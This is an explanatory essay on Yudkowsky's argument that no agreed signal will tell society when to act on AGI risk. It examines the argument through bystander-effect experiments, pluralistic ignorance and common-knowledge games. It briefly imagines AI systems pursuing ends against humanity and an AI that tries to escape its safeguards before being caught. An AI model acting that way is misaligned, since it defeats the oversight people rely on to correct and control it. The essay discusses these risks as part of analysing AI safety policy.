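# The fire-alarm argument about AI risk: waiting for decisive evidence or acting early

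## What does it mean to say there is no fire alarm for AI?

The fire-alarm argument is about when to act on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on those dangers, made it in an October 2017 essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He argued that no event will make it clear to everyone at once that it is time to act, and that people who wait for such an event will act too late or not at all. His central comparison, drawn from social psychology, is to how people in a group behave when smoke enters the room.

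Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do, but there has never been an agreed test for it. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed defining it as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. They complained that the criteria shift whenever a machine masters something that once seemed to need a human mind. They scored systems on ten abilities worth 10% each. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, scored 57% overall, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Because the scores are so uneven, observers can look at the same results and disagree about whether AGI is close.

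Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Yudkowsky worries that people will build systems more capable than themselves before they have solved it, and that those systems will then pursue other ends at humanity's expense. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists loss of control as one of several risks, alongside malicious uses such as cyberattacks and systemic effects such as those on jobs. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

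### The essay and the view it answered

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Its mission then was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which announced the essay as a new blog post in its *October 2017 Newsletter*. MIRI now wants an immediate halt to work that advances general AI capabilities, a position set out in the 2026 post *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*.

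Yudkowsky's 2017 essay argued against the common opinion that AGI was too far off for anyone to do useful work on alignment yet. He thought people who held this opinion were implicitly planning to wait for an event that would show everyone AGI was near and it was time to begin. He replied that researchers had already published agendas of work to do, that an alien fleet due in thirty years would be worth preparing for now, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell had observed, and that people have a poor record of noticing when a technology is close. The essay's title comes from his further reply that no such event will ever occur.

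### Common knowledge and pluralistic ignorance

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), each student comes to class already knowing that Peter, the instructor, will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. Then one of them says aloud that Peter will be late again. The students learn nothing new about Peter, but each now knows that the others know, and his lateness becomes common knowledge. A student who wanted to go for coffee, but did not want to be seen walking out on a class that might be about to start, can now leave.

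Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which people privately doubt that all is well but take each other's outward calm as a sign that it is. Psychologists use the term more broadly, for any case in which members of a group systematically misjudge what their peers think, feel or privately do. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) traces the idea to the social psychologist Floyd Allport. In a familiar example, a lecturer finishes a difficult passage and invites questions. None of the students followed it, but no one raises a hand for fear of asking a stupid question, so each student concludes that the others understood.

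*The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance*, a philosophy paper, gives exact conditions for the phenomenon. Applied to students at a lecture, they are that every student believes the material was difficult, believes that all the others think it wasn't, acts as if it wasn't because honesty might carry a social cost, and treats the others' behaviour as strong evidence of what they believe. The paper added the social cost to an earlier definition. Yudkowsky's argument depends on this addition, because a public statement that the lecture was hard might lead all the students to raise their hands if they had kept quiet out of embarrassment, but not many if they had kept quiet out of laziness.

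### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky uses "fire alarm" to mean an event that makes it common knowledge that the time has come to act on AI risk and that doing so is socially acceptable. He argues that there will be no such event for AI.

1. In company, people hold back from reacting to an ambiguous danger because they are afraid of looking foolish. Yudkowsky's evidence is a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students often stayed in a room filling with smoke if the people beside them seemed calm.

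2. They mistake this fear for doubt about the facts. To themselves they seem to be wondering whether there is really a fire. But smoke from under a door is better evidence of fire than a ringing alarm is, and Yudkowsky could not remember a single alarm in his life that had turned out to mean a fire. If hesitation followed the odds, people would hesitate more at the alarm than at the smoke. In his account they do the reverse.

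3. A literal fire alarm gets people moving because it takes away the embarrassment. Everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it, so nobody loses face by walking out.

4. Signs that AGI is coming will resemble the smoke. Some will be good evidence, but people will be able to argue about every one of them.

5. So no event short of a working AGI will do for AI what the alarm does in a building.

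6. Whoever waits for one will therefore wait too long. In the likely case the agreed signal never comes and the person never acts. If it does come, everyone else starts work at the same moment, and one more pair of hands adds little. The passage that MIRI chose for its newsletter puts the second outcome this way: "Not act until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

The argument depends heavily on the claim that every sign will be arguable, and Yudkowsky gave a reason for this beyond experts' general stubbornness. When a machine does something impressive, AI may have come closer to general intelligence, or the task may have been easier than people thought. The tasks that machines master first will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so the second explanation is always available and often right. For example, some people had expected that a computer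 would need real progress towards AGI to win the world chess championship, but when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned mostly about chess. In Bayesian terms, a success shifts the odds between two explanations only by the ratio of how probable it was under each. If it was about equally probable under both, neither believers nor sceptics have reason to change their odds.

Yudkowsky took AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, as a sign that existing techniques would go further than expected, because its methods looked fairly general to him. But he did not know whether it meant AGI would arrive within ten years, and anyone could still say in public, without looking silly, that Go had merely turned out to be easy.

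He also reviewed what prominent researchers had said would change their minds. One thing was seeing how to build AGI with their present tools, but nearly everyone will see that only when somebody has almost built it. Another was finding that their work no longer felt hard, but companies pay frontier researchers to do whatever is hard at the time, so their work can keep feeling hard until AGI is built. The third was a machine that seemed intelligent in conversation in ways they could not explain, which Yudkowsky thought would already be an AGI.

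### What the essay leaves open

Yudkowsky's title means only that there will be no agreed signal. He expected warning signs and thought some had already appeared. He did not claim to know that AGI was near. He thought nobody could tell how many discoveries were still missing, and that nobody would be able to tell after the next breakthrough either.

He accepted that public opinion might shift considerably before AGI arrived. More eminent scientists might voice concern. Many striking research papers might worry sceptics enough to say that AGI was perhaps fifteen years off, and shortly before it arrived, it might become respectable to say ten. Even then, he expected others to point to what machines could not yet do and call the worried people alarmists. Any panic, he thought, would happen for bad reasons, and its timing would be a coincidence. He also conceded that some future development might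 change the situation in a way he could not foresee.

He ruled out an unmistakable sign, before AGI itself, "that everyone knows and agrees on" and that would free people from the fear of worrying too early. This standard is so demanding that the prediction is safer than it sounds. It would survive a steep rise in public concern, or even concern among a majority of experts. Katja Grace (2021), who studies AI forecasting at the research group AI Impacts and disagrees with much of the essay, also finds a bolder claim in it, that the present "uncertainty" will continue "fairly uniformly until AGI". Events could count against that claim much more easily, since it would only take a gradual shift in what people feel able to say.

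### A test for two kinds of doubt

Yudkowsky offered a thought experiment to help people tell whether uncertainty or embarrassment is holding them back. Someone thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within N years, and this feels like too little to act on. They then imagine that everyone else on Earth gives the same estimate and considers it right and proper to carry out some policy P at those odds, and they ask themselves whether doing P feels different.

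Suppose a machine-learning researcher puts the chance at 50% within fifteen years but holds off on moving into alignment, telling herself that a coin-flip is a poor basis for changing careers. In the imagined world the odds are the same, but her colleagues share her estimate and would think the move sensible. If she would now make it without much worry, she was held back by what her colleagues would think rather than by the odds. If she would still stay where she is, her doubt is about the move itself. She may think alignment research is useless at this stage, or that she would be bad at it.

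The test is imperfect because more than embarrassment changes between the two worlds. If everyone else arrived at 50% independently, their agreement would be evidence, and she would have better grounds for her own estimate. Some policies also work better when others adopt them. A laboratory loses ground to its rivals if it slows down alone, but not if they all slow down together, so its directors could feel quite differently about P in the imagined world even if they are not embarrassed in this one. The test works best when P is something a person can do alone and the imagined crowd has no information that she lacks, and the career change comes close to meeting both conditions.

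Waiting can help a researcher who lacks facts, since the coming years will probably supply some. But if she is afraid of her colleagues' opinion, new facts that they dispute won't relieve her fear, and Yudkowsky thought all the new facts would be disputed. He therefore expected this nervousness to last however close AGI came.

### Fire alarms and warning shots

People who hope for a decisive event often have a different one in mind, an accident or a narrow escape, usually called a warning shot. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of human extinction, that could move people to prevent worse. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, an explainer by specialists and volunteers, traces the term in this field to a 2019 article by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Some writers use the term only for disasters with mass deaths, while others would include an AI system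 that tried to escape its safeguards and was caught before it did any harm.

An event can be a fire alarm without involving any harm or misbehaviour. AISafety.info's *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives the example of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, provided that people had widely agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. AI systems have since performed at gold-medal level, as Bengio and colleagues record, but there was no such agreement, so the result was another impressive achievement rather than a fire alarm.

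Sources differ on what a fire alarm would make common knowledge. AISafety.info ties it to the news that AGI may be imminent, and notes that later writers sometimes leave out the social psychology. The EA Forum wiki entry *Warning shot* ties it to a technology's threat to humanity's existence. Yudkowsky's version concerns what people may do without shame. It is the hardest to satisfy, because everyone could agree that AGI was two years away and be delighted, or agree that it was dangerous and still think it odd for a particular person or government to act. A warning shot can become a fire alarm if it leads everyone to the same conclusion about what to do and everyone knows that it has. If people argue afterwards about what caused it or what it proved, it was only more ambiguous evidence.

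### What has to be true

The argument needs all of the following claims, or something close to them.

1. Fear of looking foolish is a main reason why people in groups are slow to respond to danger.
2. Literal fire alarms get people out of buildings chiefly by making it acceptable to leave.
3. The people who hold back on AI risk do so largely from the same fear, and would act sooner without it.
4. Nobody can read the approach of AGI from outside the leading project clearly enough to convince the rest.
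5. Without an agreed signal, the ordinary build-up of evidence and discussion will not move societies to act in time.
6. A smaller AI disaster will not do the job either, because institutions that have failed badly do not become competent at the next prompt.
7. Nobody can manufacture the missing signal by getting people to agree in advance on what should count as one.
8. Work that people can do now is useful enough to justify the risk of starting too early.

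## Why do people in groups sit still when smoke fills a room?

The fire-alarm argument starts from the claim that people in groups are slow to respond to danger largely because they are afraid of looking foolish. Yudkowsky's evidence is an experiment on a few dozen students. The presence of others almost certainly slowed their response, but fear of looking foolish is only one of several possible explanations. Which explanation is right matters for AI, because an event that removed embarrassment would not prompt people to act if they were waiting for somebody else to do the work.

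### The smoke experiment

For *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Latané and Darley invited male students to an interview about life at an urban university. While the students filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room, the experimenters let smoke in through a small wall vent and watched through a one-way window. They ended the session if nobody had reported the smoke within six minutes of the first person noticing it. By then the smoke made it hard to see.

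| Who was in the room | Sessions | Sessions in which a real participant reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 24 | 18 (75%) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Three students | 8 | 3 (38%) |

Half of the students who were alone reported the smoke within two minutes of noticing it. Nine of the ten who sat with actors kept working on the questionnaire while coughing, rubbing their eyes and waving the smoke away from their faces. Only three of the 24 students in groups of three reported the smoke at all, and only one of them did so in the first four minutes, before the room became unpleasant.

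A group of three has three chances to produce a reporter, so the 38% rate for groups understates how much the presence of others discouraged each student. If each student had been as likely to report the smoke as he was alone, all three would have stayed silent in under 2% of groups (0.25³), and about 98% would have contained a reporter. If group members act independently, a group rate of 38% corresponds to a rate of about 15% for each member, since 1 − 0.855³ is about 0.375. On that assumption, the presence of two other ordinary students cut a person's chance of reporting from 75% to about 15%, which is close to the effect of two actors told to do nothing.

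Because the sample was only eight groups, the 95% confidence interval for the 38% is wide, from about 9% to 76%. Even the top of that range is far below 98%.

Grace thinks the groups made up entirely of real students are more interesting than those with actors. A student sitting with two calm actors can reasonably take some notice of them, since they seem to have looked at the smoke and found nothing wrong. In the groups of three real students, nobody had been told to act calm, but most of the groups still sat there.

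Students in groups also took longer to notice the smoke. The median was under five seconds for people alone and 20 seconds for the first person to notice in a group. Latané and Darley attributed the delay to manners, since people alone look around a room, while people among strangers keep their eyes on their papers to avoid seeming to stare. The 15-second difference is too short to explain six minutes of silence, but it shows that company was affecting the students before they had anything to be embarrassed about.

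Afterwards the experimenters asked the silent students what they had been thinking. They were unsure what the smoke was, but they all said they had rejected the idea of a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Several thought the experimenters had released smog to simulate city life, and two students from different groups suggested a "truth gas" that would make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Nearly all of the silent students claimed to have paid little or no attention to the other people in the room.

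### Rival explanations

Latané and Darley favoured pluralistic ignorance as the explanation. On their account, each student took the calm of the other two as a sign that the smoke was harmless, although none of the three had independently judged it to be. The interviews fit this account well, because the students said they had not believed there was a fire.

Grace uses the term "fear shame" for the hypothesis that people act less cautiously in public because they expect others to judge them for looking afraid. On this account, a student who half suspects a fire may stay seated because he doesn't want to be the one who jumps up. Fear shame and pluralistic ignorance usually occur together, since people have to hide their worry before others can mistake them for calm. A one-way mirror would separate the two effects, because a student who could see the others without being seen could still be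 reassured by their calm but wouldn't have to worry about their judgment.

The interviews seem to count against fear shame, since nobody said he had wanted to leave but felt too embarrassed. Grace doesn't give this much weight. Someone who sees an ambiguous sign and doesn't want to look scared has a motive to interpret it as harmless, and he may not notice he is doing so. Yudkowsky similarly argues that people mistake their fear for doubt about the facts. But if that is right, the interviews can't support him either, because a student who honestly took the smoke for steam would give the same answer as one who had talked himself into it.

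Diffusion of responsibility is the idea that each bystander feels less obliged to act when others could, and expects less of the blame if nobody does. This better explains why students didn't report the smoke than why they stayed in the room. A student who is willing to let someone else find the experimenter still has a reason to leave for his own safety.

The students may also have been pooling information sensibly. Grace points out that if three people have looked at some smoke and are doubtful overall, it may be right to do nothing, whereas one doubtful person alone should often investigate. People in groups and people alone would then behave differently without either being wrong.

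Grace suspects that fear has no special role. She would also find it hard to do some harmless things in company, such as wearing a cape, or walking out of a questionnaire session because hundred-dollar bills seem to be falling outside the window. She calls a person "groupstruck" if being watched by others hinders them in any way, and suggests several possible reasons for it. People may like doing what others do, or hate to make a scene. They may also feel that leaving a group is a bid for the others to follow. A student may avoid suggesting that they all go outside because he would rather not find out, in front of everyone, whether he has the standing to lead them.

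Grace suggests a way to tell the fear of seeming to claim leadership from fear shame. Suppose the student says, as he leaves, that he is an unreasonably cautious person. This would make leaving harder if he was afraid of looking frightened, but easier if he was afraid of seeming to lead, because it tells the others that they needn't come. Grace's intuition is that the remark would help. This is one person's introspection, but it would be easy to test in an experiment.

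| Explanation | When company should slow people down | What should get them moving |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic ignorance | When they can see others staying calm | One visibly worried companion, or a danger too plain to misread |
| Fear shame | When others can see how they react | Any assurance that caution won't look silly |
| Diffusion of responsibility | When they know that others could act, seen or unseen | Being the only person who can help |
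| Pooling of information | When others have had the same chance to judge | Evidence strong enough to outweigh the others' judgement |
| Groupstruck | Whenever the sensible act is an unusual one, dangerous or not | An excuse, an order, or somebody else going first |

There is good evidence that people conform when nobody is in danger. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after a row of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated this with 210 subjects, each in a group with five actors, and found an error rate of 33%, much like Asch's. When they paid people for correct answers, the rate fell to 25%. When they used political statements instead of lines, 38% of the answers conformed. Lines on a card don't frighten people, so fear of looking frightened can't explain the errors.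 But about two thirds of the answers about lines were correct, even though the actors all agreed. Smoke from a vent is much more ambiguous than a line, and in the smoke experiment nearly everybody went along with the group.

More recently, Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) argued that the presence of other bystanders increases a person's distress, and that reflexes of avoidance and freezing then take over, more strongly in some personalities than in others. Their explanation does not involve reputation or reasoning.

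### When bystanders cannot see one another

In an earlier experiment by Darley and Latané, participants could not see how others reacted. The two had become interested in bystanders after the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 neighbours were said to have watched without helping, though later researchers have questioned that story. Students sat in separate rooms for the experiment and talked over an intercom about the personal problems of college life in a city. As Barleben and O’Mahony explain in the textbook chapter *Bystander Effect*, the other voices were recordings, one of which began to sound like someone having an epileptic seizure. Some students believed they were the only listener, some that there was one other, and some that there were four others.

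Eighty-five percent of the students who thought they were alone with the victim went for help before his voice cut out. The figure was 62% among those who thought one other person was listening and 31% among those who thought four others were. This is the bystander effect, in which a person is less likely to respond to an emergency when others are present.

Pluralistic ignorance can't explain the result, because the students couldn't tell whether the other listeners were calm. Fear shame also explains it poorly, since the other listeners couldn't tell how a student had reacted. Diffusion of responsibility predicts both the effect and its growth with the number of listeners. It also fits the emergency, because someone else was in danger and one helper would have been enough.

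Darley and Latané concluded that several mechanisms are probably at work. Grace accepts that this may be true, but dislikes needing two theories for two such similar results. Her discomfort is understandable, but the two emergencies differ in the ways that matter. The seizure was fairly obvious and threatened someone else, while the smoke was ambiguous and threatened the people looking at it.

Stalder's *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers* (2008), which reanalysed a 1981 review of the field by Latané and Steve Nida, gives some further support for more than one mechanism. Stalder looked at the chance that a victim gets help from anyone. When bystanders could communicate only in a restricted way, victims were more likely to get help from a group than from one person, and larger groups were better. When bystanders could communicate fully, a larger group made no difference. More people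 should mean more chances of help, but something about full communication seems to have cancelled that advantage. This would be expected if calm faces or fear of judgement add to the effect of diffusion.

The seizure experiment is harder to reconcile with the fire-alarm argument than the smoke experiment is. By a fire alarm, Yudkowsky means a signal that lets everyone know that everyone else has seen the danger, and he thinks one will never come for AI. Such a signal should help people who are misreading each other's calm or are afraid of looking silly. But the students in the seizure experiment held back because they believed that others had heard the seizure too. If machine-learning researchers are quiet about AI risk because they assume that somebody better placed is dealing with it, a public signal would not prompt them to speak up, and it might even reassure them that plenty of people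 were now working on the problem.

### How the findings have held up

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the smoke experiment. The closest is a filmed rerun featuring Dominic Abrams, a professor of psychology. Abrams told Grace that it was a genuine experiment with real participants, but that his team never wrote it up. The film shows only people who were alone or with actors. Abrams recalled that the team also tested groups of three real participants, and that people were always slower when they were not alone. One woman who stayed in her seat says in the film that she "was looking for some sort of reaction from someone else". Her remark fits pluralistic ignorance, although Grace thinks that the people who sat still in the film don't all look relaxed. The experiment is weak evidence because it is unpublished and Abrams remembers it only in outline, but its results agree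 with the original's.

The published evidence on fire alarms is better. Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, tested 150 people one at a time, in a real room or a virtual copy of it, and set off an alarm. Compared with a control group, participants were less likely to leave if a bystander stayed put and more likely to leave if the bystander got up. The bystander who stayed put had less influence in virtual reality than in the real room, while the one who got up had about the same influence in both.

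The general finding that people help less in company rests on much stronger evidence than the smoke experiment alone. Latané and Nida's review covered 56 comparisons, and in 48 of them people on their own helped more often, according to Barleben and O'Mahony. About 75% of people alone helped, compared with fewer than 53% of people in groups. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants and found an average effect of −0.35 standard deviations. If willingness to help follows a bell curve, the typical person in company would be about as willing to help as someone at the 36th percentile of people alone. This difference is real but modest, and far smaller than the drop in the smoke experiment.

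Fischer and colleagues also found that the effect was weaker when the other bystanders were real participants instead of passive actors, and when they were not strangers. This suggests that the best-known experiments, which used actors and strangers, are close to a worst case.

The effect was also weaker in dangerous emergencies, and in some it disappeared or reversed. The British Psychological Society reported an experiment by Fischer in which participants had the chance to help a woman when a man became violent. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was a large brute, company made little difference, with 44% of those alone and 40% of those with company going to help.

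*Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, a 2025 paper, cites the meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues as evidence that there is no bystander effect in violent or dangerous emergencies. Fischer and colleagues' own summary is more careful, reporting a weaker effect in dangerous emergencies overall and a reversal only in certain ones. They suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, become more agitated and so help more.

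This explanation makes the finding less reassuring about AI, because it depends on people recognising the danger. A fire in the building would have been as dangerous as most of the emergencies in the meta-analysis, but the students in the smoke experiment saw only smoke and decided it was steam. Yudkowsky thinks every sign of dangerous AI will be open to a similarly harmless interpretation. If he is right, the relevant results are those for ambiguous situations, where the bystander effect is strongest. If an AI event were more obviously dangerous, like the large brute, people in groups might respond to it quite well.

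Most of the experiments used mild emergencies, because researchers can't ethically stage serious violence in front of people who think it is real. For *Would I be Helped?* (2019), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues instead studied security-camera footage of 219 real conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious assaults. At least one bystander stepped in to calm the conflict or help a victim in 90.9% of them, and an average of nearly four did so per conflict. The odds that somebody would intervene rose by about 10% with each additional bystander.

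Philpot and colleagues measured how likely it is that at least one bystander will act. The bystander effect concerns how likely each person is to act, so these results don't overturn it, though they are often said to. An average of 16 bystanders saw each conflict. If each of them had been as inhibited as the students in the groups of three, with only a 15% chance of acting, the chance that at least one would act would be 1 − 0.85¹⁶, or about 93%. So a victim can be fairly safe in a crowd even if everyone in it is much more hesitant than they would be alone. We can't tell from the footage whether these bystanders were more hesitant, because it has no comparison with people who were alone.

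Research since 2020 has mostly added exceptions. In the field experiments reported in *Neighbourhood wealth, not urbanicity, predicts prosociality towards strangers* (2020), 42.7% of people walking alone helped a stranger who had dropped something, compared with 20.2% of people walking with someone else. The walkers presumably knew their companions, so knowing the other bystander doesn't always prevent the effect. Drivers were about as likely to stop for a pedestrian when they had a passenger as when they were alone. *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* (January 2026) still lists diffusion of responsibility, pluralistic ignorance and fear of embarrassment as possible reasons for inaction, and describes the influence of other bystanders as unclear. After nearly sixty years, researchers haven't agreed on an explanation, and the evidence doesn't single out the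 one that Yudkowsky's argument requires.

### Is the group wrong, or the person alone?

Grace questions the assumption, found in most accounts of the smoke experiment, that the students in groups got it wrong. There was no fire, so the students who stayed put were correct. People alone may have poor judgement and check things that don't need checking, while in groups, other people's composure and a little embarrassment bring them back to a sensible level of caution. She finds this at least plausible, since humans may be better adapted to dealing with risks in groups. People also often warn about the danger of starting a panic, which would be odd if groups always erred towards calm.

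The groups' decision to stay was sound only if the risk was reasonable given what the students could see. The lack of a fire is little defense, because experimenters never put their participants in real danger, so even a person who ignored every sign of fire would be safe in the laboratory.

Some made-up numbers suggest that the others' calm was not a good enough reason to stay seated. Suppose that walking down the corridor to report the smoke takes two minutes, and that sitting through a real fire carries a 1% chance of losing fifty years of life. Fifty years is about 26 million minutes, so if there is a fire, staying loses an average of 260,000 minutes of life. The walk is then worthwhile whenever the chance of fire is above about 1 in 130,000. Suppose also that smoke from a vent means fire one time in a hundred, and that a person is ten times as likely to sit calmly if there is no fire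 as if there is one. Two calm companions who had judged the matter independently would lower the chance of fire to about 1 in 10,000, and the student should still get up. In the experiment, each person was also watching the others, so their judgments were not independent and their calm was weaker evidence than this. Taking the others' reactions into account could perhaps justify a minute of hesitation, but it could hardly justify staying until the smoke made it difficult to see.

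The calculation is clear because the precaution takes only two minutes. Grace suggests that embarrassment may be useful when precautions require large sacrifices, since it restrains people who would otherwise take them too readily. A researcher who changes careers, or a government that stops a profitable line of work, gives up much more than two minutes. Someone could therefore think the students were foolish to sit in the smoke and still think a cautious AI researcher is right to wait.

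Social pressure can also push people to take precautions. Grace asked people on Twitter whether they more often wanted to take a precaution and feared being judged for it, or wanted to take none and feared being judged for that. The first was more common, but a decent fraction chose the second. Being the only person in a room without a mask is a familiar example. The poll is weak evidence, since it reached only whoever happened to see it. Grace thinks the pressures against showing fear are somewhat stronger overall, but that fear shame, though real, is less widespread than the smoke experiment suggests and may not be a very natural category. Yudkowsky's argument depends on a much stronger claim, that fear of looking foolish is a main cause of inaction.

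### From a waiting room to a profession

The students were strangers who had six minutes and hardly spoke to each other. AI researchers have years, and they can raise a worry with one friend over lunch first. Pluralistic ignorance should therefore be harder to sustain among them, because it depends on people not finding out what others think. Grace and others surveyed a large number of machine-learning researchers, and the median respondent gave about a 5% chance that the long-run effects of AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. A researcher who privately worries about this can look up the figure and learn that many colleagues do too.

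It is less clear that fear of judgement fades with time. Fischer and colleagues found a weaker bystander effect among people who knew each other, and Barleben and O'Mahony describe experiments by Mark Levine and Simon Crowther in which the effect depended on who the other bystanders were. Women said they would be more likely to intervene in an attack on a woman if they were among other women, and less likely if they were among men. So a researcher surrounded by worried colleagues might speak up more readily than one who is alone. But a reputation for alarmism can affect someone's next job application, whereas embarrassment in front of strangers ends with the experiment. Bystander experiments don't put participants' careers at risk, so they can't show how strongly that risk would influence people.

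Having experts in a group probably both helps and hinders action. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, a 2015 review, mentions a study in which experts relied less than untrained people on information from others, which would make experts less prone to copying the calm of people around them. Non-experts seem to hold back when an expert is present. *Bystanders’ willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest*, a 2024 study, found that people were less willing to attempt a rescue if they identified someone more competent among the bystanders. In a cardiac arrest, holding back makes sense as long as the more competent person acts. With AI, the people whom politicians and the public regard as most competent include many who are building the technology, and these experts disagree about the danger.

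The largest difference between the smoke experiment and AI is that people have already spoken up about AI. The experiment covers the time before anyone speaks up, but Yudkowsky and others had been warning of the danger for years when he wrote his essay in 2017. By then it mattered more whether others would follow. Grace expects each person who leaves the room to make it easier for the next, and Kinateder and Warren's participants did leave more often when a bystander got up. Latané and Darley's experiment doesn't show whether others follow, because they counted a group as having responded as soon as one student reported the smoke.

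## How do real fire alarms get people out of buildings?

Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm empties a building by making it common knowledge that nobody will look foolish for leaving. An alarm could work this way, but evacuation researchers find that occupants often ignore alarms, and that a person telling them to leave is more effective than a louder or more public signal.

### A two-person example

Suppose Ana and Ben share an office and each has caught a faint smell of smoke. Each would feel silly walking out alone but would rather go out together than sit there. Some made-up payoffs express this:

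| | Ben leaves | Ben stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana leaves** | 2 for each | 0 for Ana, 1 for Ben |
| **Ana stays** | 1 for Ana, 0 for Ben | 1 for each |

Staying is worth 1 to Ana whatever Ben does. Leaving is worth 2 if he comes too and 0 if he doesn't, so she should leave only if she thinks he is more likely than not to come. Anyone who has smelled nothing will stay.

If Ana thinks Ben probably hasn't noticed the smoke, she stays. Ben reasons the same way about her, so they both stay even though both have smelled it. Now suppose Ana sees Ben sniff the air, but he doesn't see her looking. She knows he has noticed, but he still thinks she probably hasn't, so he will stay, and therefore so will she. If Ben also secretly sees Ana sniff the air, they still stay, because she doesn't know he saw her. More secret glimpses only move the doubt one step further along. But if a bell rings and each sees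 the other look up, neither has any doubt left about who has heard it.

The bell still doesn't guarantee that they leave. If each expects the other to ignore it, both will stay, since a payoff of 1 is better than 0. They also need to expect each other to treat a bell as a reason to go. In *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* (2025), Pinker calls commonly known solutions like this conventions, and gives driving on the right as an example. He adds that nobody has to work through the endless chain of "she knows that he knows", because a conspicuous public event can create common knowledge at once.

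People do seem to reason about public events in this way. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, showed 57 people cartoons of two security guards who both saw a student spill coffee. When the guards had watched in view of each other, 89.5% of viewers agreed that each guard knew that the other knew, and so on indefinitely. When bookshelves hid the guards from each other, 17.5% agreed. A fire bell is about as public as an event can be, so it very probably gives everyone in earshot common knowledge that a bell is ringing, but it's less clear that it gives them common knowledge of anything more useful.

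### When common knowledge makes people act

Kyle Thomas, Pinker and two colleagues ran an experiment much like Ana and Ben's problem, pairing people as a butcher and a baker. Each person could work with their partner on hot dogs and buns, or work alone for a smaller but certain profit. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), about 15% chose to work together when they knew privately that it would pay. That rose to about 50% when the partners had some knowledge of what the other knew, and 85% when a loudspeaker had announced it to both. Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* reported that the study comprised four experiments on 1,033 people.

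This is good evidence for part of Yudkowsky's account. People who would act if others did are much more willing to act after a public announcement, even of a fact they already knew.

Unlike the butcher and the baker, who each wanted to do what the other did, people in many emergencies would rather somebody else acted. *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (Thomas, De Freitas and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments on problems of this kind. Jarrett (2016) describes the design in *The Bystander Effect is about more than the diffusion of responsibility*. More than 2,000 online volunteers, in groups of two or five, imagined that they rented market stalls and earned $1 a day. Sometimes the manager needed one merchant's help, which cost the helper half of that day's earnings. If nobody helped, everyone lost the whole dollar. Some participants learned of the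 need from a loudspeaker, and others from a private messenger, who also told them various things about what the other merchants knew.

Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma, and it shows why a public announcement can do harm as well as good. A merchant who helps is certain to keep 50 cents, while one who holds back keeps the dollar unless all the others hold back too. If all the merchants reason alike and know that they face the same choice, each helps just often enough that helping and holding back pay equally well, which requires a 50% chance that all the others hold back. With two merchants, each helps half the time. With five, each holds back with probability 0.5^(1/4), or about 84%, and so helps only 16% of the time. The chance that anybody helps falls from 75% with two merchants to 58% with five.

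The participants behaved roughly as the theory predicts. In an extract from his book in Behavioral Scientist, Pinker reports that they tended to volunteer when they alone had received the message, and to hold back when they knew that another merchant had been told and that he didn't know they knew. After a loudspeaker announcement, the rate of volunteering was between these two, and people in groups of five helped less than people in pairs. Group size made little or no difference when the message was private. Campos-Mercade (2021), in *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect*, tested the same explanation in a separate laboratory game and also found support for it.

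Thomas and his colleagues accept that a game about imaginary stalls gives up some realism. If the result carries over to real emergencies, a public signal will help people who are afraid to move alone, but may make each person less likely to do a job that needs only one volunteer. For example, a bell that everyone hears may get people to walk out, but each of them may leave somebody else to phone the fire brigade.

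### Why Grace doubts the common-knowledge account

Grace argues that alarms can't reliably produce common knowledge that leaving is acceptable, because people so often ignore them. In the filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the people sitting with actors stayed where they were even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. Many grew increasingly nervous, and quite a few assumed someone would lead them out if it mattered. Grace also collected a month's worth of tweets from people ignoring alarms in an airport, a hospital and other buildings.

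She argues that anyone who knows about such cases can't conclude from a fire alarm that everybody now considers it fine to leave, because sometimes people don't. Others therefore can't count on that person having drawn this conclusion.

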